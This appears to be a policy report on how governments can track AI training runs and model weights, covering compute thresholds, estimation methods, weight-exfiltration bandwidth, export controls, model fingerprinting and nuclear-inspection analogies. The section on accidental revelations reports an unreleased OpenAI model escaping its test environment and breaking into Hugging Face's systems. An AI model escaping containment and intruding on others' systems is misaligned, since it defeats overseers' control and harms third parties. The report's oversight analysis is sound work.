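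Outsiders can check whether developers meet a related duty to publish a summary of each model's training data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. That may be lawful if they share a base model, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. Even a published list of models might therefore be hard to match with product names.

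Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in March 2026, before the AI Office could fine anyone, one of its officials said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summaries. This is also a reason to doubt that developers will disclose information voluntarily.

### State laws and China's filing system

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both the original run and later training. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Developers can be penalized up to $1 million for false or misleading statements about catastrophic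 risk.

California does not require anyone to report that a training run has started or how many FLOP it used. The summaries might reveal that a powerful unreleased model exists, but they come from the developer, and the state has no independent record to compare them with.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state is setting up an oversight office in its financial regulator. The law was due to take effect in January 2027.

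China's filing rules apply to public AI services rather than training runs. Before a company launches a chatbot or other generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Officials review the training data and how the service answers sensitive questions. The regulator publishes the names of approved services, which numbered 346 by the end of March 2025. A company that trains a model but never offers it to the Chinese public does not have to file under these rules, however large the run.

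| Rule | What triggers it | What the government receives | When | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of 2023 | Run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | Plans, security measures, test results, cluster locations | Before and during the run | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25 FLOP | FLOP estimate and method | Within two weeks of knowing the run will pass the threshold | AI Office | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
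| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | After incidents and about every three months | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports | Within 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's filing rules | Public AI service | Security assessment and filing | Before launch | Internet regulator | In force |

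Britain has no such duty. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify reported compute or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that nonprofits, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to check such claims.

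The AI Office could check a developer's reported FLOP against its electricity use, using documents it can already request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer's technical documentation must cover both computing resources and energy consumption. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of the power of the 10^26 run, or 3.5 to 4.5 megawatts for 90 days, for a total of 7.5 to 10 gigawatt-hours. A developer that understated its FLOP would also have to understate its electricity use, which a utility or cloud provider records separately. The check doesn't work if the developer never mentions the run.

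### Noticing a run that nobody reported

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute once the model is public. Epoch AI looks through the releases of companies with enough hardware, the top of public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded open models. The calculation is straightforward if the developer has disclosed either the model's size and training data or the chips used and the training time. Epoch AI could make a high-precision estimate for only nine of the 33 models on its list.

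For many models whose training compute is not known, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When it tested this method on the models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Its estimates for another 22 models were too uncertain to place them on either side.

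The AI Office can use estimates this rough to decide which developers to question. Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even without a notification from the developer, and can then ask the developer for records. But the method doesn't work for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and now include most of the leading systems. It also can't detect unreleased models.

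Cloud providers' billing records could point to a training run in progress. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. It would also be less accurate if a customer split a run among several providers, and it would not detect runs in a company's own data centers.

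Employees can report a training run wherever it takes place. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, and SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious risks. A large run involves engineers, accountants and data center staff, though many of them would not know whether the company had notified anyone. The AI Act's numerical threshold has an advantage over a vague rule because it is easy to explain to an engineer, who may well know the size of the run.

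Accidents sometimes reveal models that developers have not released. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue. OpenAI published its full report on August 26, more than a month after the incident. In November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and whether they had affected the EU.

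### Why a FLOP threshold fits less well than it did

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is about half the compute used to train GPT-4. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, a developer would need well over 10^27 FLOP today to match GPT-4's position in early 2023, so the threshold now covers many models far from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

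Raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would keep the number of covered models small for only a few years. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but it had made no commitment by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

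Updating the compute threshold would not solve a deeper problem. Developers now get more of a model's ability from work other than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Both the EU and California count this compute toward the original developer's total, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that such training can take very little compute and still improve performance significantly. Two models with the same FLOP total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

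The rules are looser when a second company does the extra training. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore train it with about 1.3 × 10^25 additional FLOP, more than the EU threshold for an entire model, without taking on those duties.

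Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to fit into a compute total. Under the guidelines, developers need not count the compute that trained the larger model, though they must generally count the compute used to generate private training data. A distilled model could therefore inherit much of the ability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own total stays below 10^25. If the same company made both, regulators probably know about the larger model, which gives them a lead on the smaller one. They may have no such lead if the developer trained the smaller model on a competitor's outputs. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

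A developer can also make a model perform better by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none imposes a duty for this use of compute, known as inference. A threshold that included inference would be hard to apply in advance, because the developer can't know how much its customers will use the model.

The AI Act's definition leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap because the OpenAI model that escaped was at that stage. But the Commission interprets the law more broadly. Its FAQ says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory might meet that test if it uses an unreleased model to write the code for its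 public products, but might not if it uses the model only for research. The FAQ is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

American state laws cover activity inside AI companies only indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits, according to Huxiu. Illinois's AI safety law goes a little further by listing development among the activities it covers, but the main disclosure duties still begin at release.

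Regulators still use compute thresholds despite these objections because the alternatives work less well before training, when notice matters most. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned from academic experts, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. A developer knows roughly how many FLOP it will use before it starts, but it can't measure a model's abilities until at least some of the training is done. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million, which is also known in advance but changes with chip prices and accounting choices. A FLOP threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to decide who must send a notification, though it is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous.

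### What evaluators inside the laboratories can see

A few outsiders can now see AI developers' work much more closely than any regulator can. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

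In its first major result, on November 5, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A regulator reading notifications would see a FLOP total for each model, which is little help in estimating the rate of improvement. An evaluator who can talk to researchers and look at internal records could also learn about a run months before release, or about a model the company never intends to sell.

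The public learned much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These arrangements also depend on the companies' consent and are designed to assess risk, so an evaluator who wasn't looking for an undeclared run could easily miss one, especially at a company with many projects.

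The European AI Office has organized a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models, so it is at least considering the approach. Its own powers are stronger than an embedded evaluator's in one way, because a developer can't lawfully refuse its formal demand for access to a model. But the Office has to know which model to ask about. An embedded evaluator could tell the Office if the agreement with the company allowed it, but companies might then give evaluators less access.

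### Training spread over many sites

Training runs are hard to split across sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less. Google and other large developers study these methods for ordinary reasons, such as limits on the power available at a single site. Satellites can still find the buildings used for a run spread over several large data centers, but an analyst who looked at each building separately would underestimate the run's size.

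Smaller groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. In 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, after using machines in many places for its reinforcement learning. It started from an existing model, so most of the training had already happened elsewhere. Covenant-72B followed in 2026, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data. By the formula in the Commission's guidelines:

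6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 1/200 of the 10^26 run, and about 1/1,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which is almost two years old. It is about half of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest treaty proposal. None of the laws above would therefore have caught any publicly known training run distributed over the internet.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in May 2026 whether a well-funded developer could use distributed training to escape compute rules. His simulation extrapolates from published experiments, and he concludes that rules with low thresholds are vulnerable. At frontier scale, distributed training becomes much less efficient and its cost rises steeply. He still sees a use for compute rules, but thinks they need to stop assuming that every large run takes place in a large, visible building.

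The result depends on how well methods tested at small scale would work in runs hundreds of times larger. Rahman generally assumes they would perform worse, and he adjusted one assumption after Covenant-72B did better than expected. But a simulation can't capture all the practical difficulties of running a secret project at many sites for months.

The run-reporting laws apply wherever the computation happens, so a developer that split a run across several sites would still have to report it. But splitting the run would make a failure to report harder to detect, and inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

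Rahman recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, using forensic accounting, and requiring owners to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Tracking and registration would work better if they started before the chips were dispersed. Forensic accounting can help even when a developer hides the hardware, because the developer still has to pay for it, but a state that funds a secret project can hide the payments too.

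## Model weights: files that can be copied

The main product of a large training run is a set of weights that fits on a disk. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about one terabyte. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a model of that size, for anyone to download.

### Why nobody can balance the count

An investigator can look for missing chips by subtraction, as in the Megaspeed case, because a chip that leaves Malaysia is no longer there.

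Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a developer cannot tell whether someone else has a copy by checking that its own file is intact.

The number of legitimate copies doesn't help either. To answer questions, a model has to sit in the memory of the chips that run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice two servers of eight. If the half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e that served users in 2025 had all run a single model of this size:

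1,700,000 × 0.5 ÷ 16 ≈ 53,000 copies

Real fleets run models of many sizes, so this shows only the scale. Operators also add and remove copies as demand changes, so one more would not stand out.

A model that runs on sixteen chips is also hard to control through hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Someone with stolen weights could run a trillion-parameter model for a few users within that limit. The 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the November 2026 rule applies could run 47 copies, at 16 chips each.

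### How long a copy takes

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

| Connection speed | Time to send one terabyte |
| --- | --- |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

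Data center connections are among the fastest in this table. A thief could also halve the copying time by storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually reduces the model's quality slightly.

Developers can limit outgoing traffic enough to slow a thief while still serving users, because a chatbot's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If each user receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes each, a thousand simultaneous users need only 1.6 megabits per second. At that speed, copying the weights out would take 58 days. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, for this reason.

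The limit works less well at a large site. A million simultaneous users need a thousand times as much traffic, and a thief who hid the file in 1% of that traffic would finish copying it in under six days. The developer therefore has to limit each group of servers separately and watch for small, steady leaks. An employee who can change the limit or carry a drive out of the building can bypass it.

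### What classification 4E091 covered

The only attempt to put model weights on the US export control list came in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which also rationed chips among countries, created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and are closed, meaning the developer has not published the weights. Sending these weights to any other country would have required a license. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

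The agency argued that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and that a terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's abilities permanently. Whoever holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, a broad exception let companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries keep weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The data centers holding the weights had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and supply chains. Most other applicants could expect a refusal. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet, since the rule put no new limits on that.

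Even with full enforcement, BIS would have learned fairly little from the rule about where weights were. Moving a copy between two American sites is not an export. Companies that used the exception had to ensure that whoever held the weights met the security conditions, but BIS described a reporting requirement only for chip shipments. It would have seen license applications, but it probably would not have known about a copy that an American company kept in Dublin.

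### Why open weights were exempt

The rule did not cover open weights, which anyone can download. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups use them to study AI safety, and small companies have built many of the leading translation applications on them. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had listed similar benefits in a 2024 report, along with risks to national security and privacy.

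The exemption also covered any closed model trained with less compute than it took to match the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal it. The compute threshold for 4E091 would therefore have risen as open models improved, and the rule would have protected only the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones.

In January 2025 hardly any models were above the threshold, so the control covered almost nothing yet.

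### Why it was never enforced, and who wanted it kept

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule two days before exporters had to comply with it, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe. Those objections apply much better to the chip quotas than to the control on weights, which the administration dropped too. The classification for weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The November 2026 rule on remote access formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

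Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, defended the rule as it was being dropped. In a statement, its president, Brad Carson, credited the rule with keeping chips and "powerful model weights" from adversaries and their trading partners. That was too generous, since nobody had yet had to comply with the rule. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, made a more careful case, calling the rule rigid but seeing value in its controls and asking for a replacement (FDD, 2025).

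The most concrete loss from dropping the rule was in cloud computing. Under the rule, BIS would presume that some rentals of computing power led to an unauthorized export of a 4E091 model, which in effect restricted what cloud providers could offer Chinese companies. The National Law Review concluded that dropping the rule appeared to reopen the gap in cloud controls. The November 2026 rule does not appear to close that gap inside the United States, where a Chinese customer could train a model on rented chips and download the weights.

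One argument against the control is that it asked closed developers for something they mostly did anyway. BIS judged that they held their best weights closely, and a license requirement does not stop theft. The control may also raise a constitutional problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. This matters most for developers who want to publish their weights. For closed weights, the case for keeping at least the security conditions on foreign storage was fairly good, because a company that saves money on security doesn't bear most of the harm from a theft.

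### Switching a model off without finding it

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export law to models in a different way, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

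Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after a review.

Whether using a model counts as exporting it is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user receives answers and never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival build a similar model from enough answers. But export law faces a similar problem with other software. Inside the United States, showing a foreigner human-readable source code counts as an export but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a skilled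 engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. Giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves would probably count as an export.

The government did not need to know where any copy was, because one company controlled all the copies that mattered and obeyed the order. The order would have had no effect on a stolen copy.

### Where closed weights are

American developers have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models themselves and sold access, as Vagle describes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights are mostly on hardware rented from cloud companies.

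Some copies are kept outside the developer's own data centers. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory installed an OpenAI model on its Venado supercomputer, which the lab uses for classified work. Google offers its Gemini models on servers in a customer's building, even at sites with no internet connection, and relies on encryption inside the chips to stop the customer from reading the weights.

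No developer publishes a full list of the places where its model weights are stored. A government could demand one from a company under its jurisdiction, and inspectors could check that each listed site exists and is secure, but they could not show that the list was complete. BIS noted in 2025 that developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so some sites on any list would also be under other governments' jurisdiction.

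### Security promises and known leaks

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five levels by the attacker that each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The law firm Hogan Lovells counts 38 methods of attack in the report, in nine categories that include stolen passwords and unknown software flaws.

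RAND's main advice is to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems. Developers have commercial reasons to spread copies more widely, and each cloud partner, foreign region or government network that holds one is another place to attack.

Laws have begun to require companies to protect model weights, but they require little checking of that protection. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but does not require outside testing. Companies hire auditors for standard certificates such as ISO 27001, but these show only that a company follows a documented security process, not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

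The best-known leaks happened without a break-in, after developers had given the files to outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. None of the leaked models was among the world's strongest.

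Thieves have also taken AI secrets besides model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology, but reportedly did not reach the systems that hold its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of it from The New York Times more than a year later. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. RAND considers such know-how far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

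These cases cannot be used to estimate how many models have had their weights stolen. The smuggling estimates rely on rough detection rates, and not even rough rates exist for weight theft. A thief who intends to use a model quietly has no reason to post it online, and the owner would find nothing missing.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, asking where the weights are is no longer useful, because anyone may have a copy and the developer can't recall or disable it. Users can also retrain the weights into thousands of variants.

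As of December 2026, the best open models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the strongest closed models on sale. Compute thresholds miss many capable open models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both figures are below the EU's threshold and at most a twentieth of the threshold in 4E091, which did not cover open weights anyway.

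Guarding closed weights can keep an ability from spreading only for a limited time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an ability falls after someone first demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors find the ability worth acquiring, whatever the controls. Even perfect security around a closed model might therefore give its owner a lead of months or a few years, which could still be enough time to prepare defenses against a dangerous ability.

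Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a possible chokepoint because a downloaded model still needs them to run, but they are a much weaker one for running a model than for training it, since 16 H100s are enough to serve a few users.

### Registers of models

Several people have proposed registering models as well as chips. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly suggested national registers in which developers would describe their large models to the government, including how they trained them and what the models could do. The lists in the EU's AI Act and China's filing system are partial versions of such registers.

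All of these would list models, not copies. One entry might stand for a single file on an isolated machine or for 53,000 copies in memory around the world. A register could still name the company responsible for each closed model and the sites where it is supposed to be, so officials would know whom to call after a theft. It might also record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, so that inspectors could recognize an exact copy. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so a thief could defeat that check in seconds.

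### Identifying a model from its answers

A model's behavior is harder to disguise. Dario Pasquini and colleagues published a tool in 2024 that sends a system as few as eight chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. It told 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. It can recognize only models already in its records, so an unreleased model would appear as a poor match to a known one.

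Tests can also detect small alterations. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sampled many answers to the same prompts from 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models and tested whether the answers could have come from the weights Meta had published. Answers from 11 of the offerings could not have. The providers had presumably compressed or modified the models, so a service's name doesn't establish which weights it runs.

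Telling a stolen copy from a distilled one is harder, because a model trained on another's answers will tend to answer like it. After its release in December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes called itself ChatGPT. That could mean DeepSeek deliberately trained it on OpenAI's outputs, or only that the web text in its training data included a lot of ChatGPT's writing.

Stronger evidence comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. The last step of a language model turns a list of *d* internal numbers into *V* scores, one for each token in its vocabulary:

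scores = *W* × internal numbers

*W* is a table of weights with *V* rows and *d* columns. *V* is usually many times larger than *d*, so the scores all lie in a *d*-dimensional slice of the possible space, and *W* alone determines which slice. Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta showed in 2024 that this slice works as a signature. A copied model has the same slice as the original, while a distilled model normally has its own, however similar its answers. But the test needs nearly complete scores, which most companies no longer reveal, and a thief could change the slice by retraining the last layer.

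Distillation also bypasses the defenses that protect the file. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of systematically querying its models to copy their abilities, and in February 2026 it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At a thousand tokens each, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the size of the weights, and would have left as ordinary customer traffic. The developer's best defense is to detect the accounts, which requires knowing who its customers are, the same problem cloud providers face.

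All of these tests work only if outsiders can query the model. A government that had stolen a rival's weights could prevent this by running them on a closed network.

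## Incomplete declarations in nuclear and chemical inspections

Inspectors have decades of experience with governments that may be hiding something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, under arrangements called safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work on chemical weapons. Both start with a state's own declaration. In Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Syria, inspectors had to judge whether that declaration left something out.

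### Why an honest plant's books don't balance

The IAEA's basic tool is material accountancy, which works like stocktaking in a shop:

opening stock + receipts − shipments = expected closing stock

Inspectors then measure the stock. The difference between the expected and measured amounts is the material unaccounted for (MUF). A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 10,000 kg, ships 9,900 kg and finds 580 kg at the end has a MUF of 20 kg.

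Some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal, because uranium passes through a plant as gas, liquid and powder, some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement has an error. At South Africa's enrichment plants, managers were unwilling to stop production to drain the condensers for a count, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Without diversion, MUF should be positive in some years and negative in others. If it is positive every year, either someone is taking material or an instrument is consistently wrong.

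At a large plant, ordinary measurement error can be bigger than a bomb. A plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel might handle 8,000 kg of it a year. If the books are typically off by 1%, that is 80 kg, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a weapon. To have a 95% chance of noticing a theft while raising false alarms only 5% of the time, the theft has to be about 3.3 times the typical error:

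3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 264 kg, or about 33 bombs

Inspectors therefore don't rely on accounts alone. FDD's *Perspectives on the DPRK* (2019) also lists plant designs, environmental samples, satellite images and remote monitoring among the foundations of the IAEA's system.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium powder because inspectors can count them, as they do the sealed fuel assemblies in a power reactor. The records should match the count exactly, except for chips scrapped without a record. Megaspeed's shortfall of 50,000 chips was 37% of its imports. If the company had scrapped 5% of its imports without recording it, that would explain only 6,800 of the missing chips.

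### Iraq: the declared material was all there

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared a research program centered on Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and found the reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running an extensive secret weapons program, part of it close to the research sites under safeguards (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995).

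The inspectors had been right about everything Iraq had declared. On routine inspections, they could visit only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason, and accounts that balanced didn't provide one. Iraq was also enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned, so few analysts were looking for it.

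In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological weapons stock without keeping proper records, and inspectors could never fully account for what it had made. The United States and Britain mistook these gaps for evidence of hidden weapons when they invaded in 2003, and the search that followed found no stockpiles. Poor records could also explain part of a chip shortfall like Megaspeed's.

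### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA responded to Iraq with a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which led to the Additional Protocol. The protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement, and the agency's board approved the protocol's model text in 1997.

| | Ordinary safeguards agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, related research, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges |
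| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities, or elsewhere by special inspection | Also other buildings on nuclear sites, and other places where they have a question to settle, usually at 24 hours' notice |
| Environmental samples | At places they already visit | Also at the additional places |

An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cloth. The cloth can pick up uranium particles that show how highly the material was enriched, sometimes years earlier.

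The wider declarations let inspectors compare more of a state's statements with one another. If a state reports making centrifuge parts but no enrichment plant, for example, inspectors can ask what the parts are for. However, the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but North Korea never has.

### North Korea: samples that did not match

In its first nuclear declaration to the IAEA, on May 4, 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and by July the results did not fit that account.

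The mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in the plutonium and the waste depends on the fuel they came from. Both materials can also show when the separation took place. One plutonium isotope decays steadily into americium, which separation removes, so plutonium separated longer ago contains more americium. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, explained the findings to the UN Security Council in April 1993, comparing the samples to "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). The waste implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium implied that there was waste the inspectors had not seen. The analysis also pointed to several separation operations instead of one.

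The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, they needed the rest of the waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. According to Blix, separating a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic meters of waste. The 8 kg needed for one bomb would fit in a coffee mug, but separating it would produce about 1,600 cubic meters of waste.

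In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building in North Korea that their hosts said had one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction, which another country gave the agency, showed a lower floor that was now hidden by earth and landscaping. Other pictures showed workers covering a second suspected waste site and planting trees and shrubs on it. North Korea refused to let the agency take samples at either place. It said the sites were military and objected to the use of information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

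On February 9, 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, the first time it had done so for an undeclared site. North Korea announced a month later that it would leave the treaty, and on April 1 the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. According to a UN history, the agency proposed in 1994 that North Korea unload the reactor's fuel in a way that preserved evidence of how the reactor had operated and how much plutonium it might have made. North Korea unloaded the fuel without preserving that evidence. Inspectors had shown that the declaration was wrong but never established by how much.

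The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, but it still learns a good deal from outside. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with photographs in North Korea's state media, which showed centrifuges on both floors. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that an extension to an enrichment facility there was externally complete by late October, after little more than a month of construction. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April that North Korea had an estimated few dozen warheads, Euronews (2026) reported. The agency could follow the construction by satellite, but it knew about the new plant's interior only from pictures that North Korea chose to publish.

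### South Africa: fifteen years of records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, and dismantled them before it signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991. It melted down the uranium and declared it as ordinary stock, without mentioning the weapons. Inspectors found several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium and had to establish whether that was all of it.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and leaves behind depleted uranium, which contains less of it than natural uranium does. The inspectors therefore tried to balance the uranium-235:

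uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

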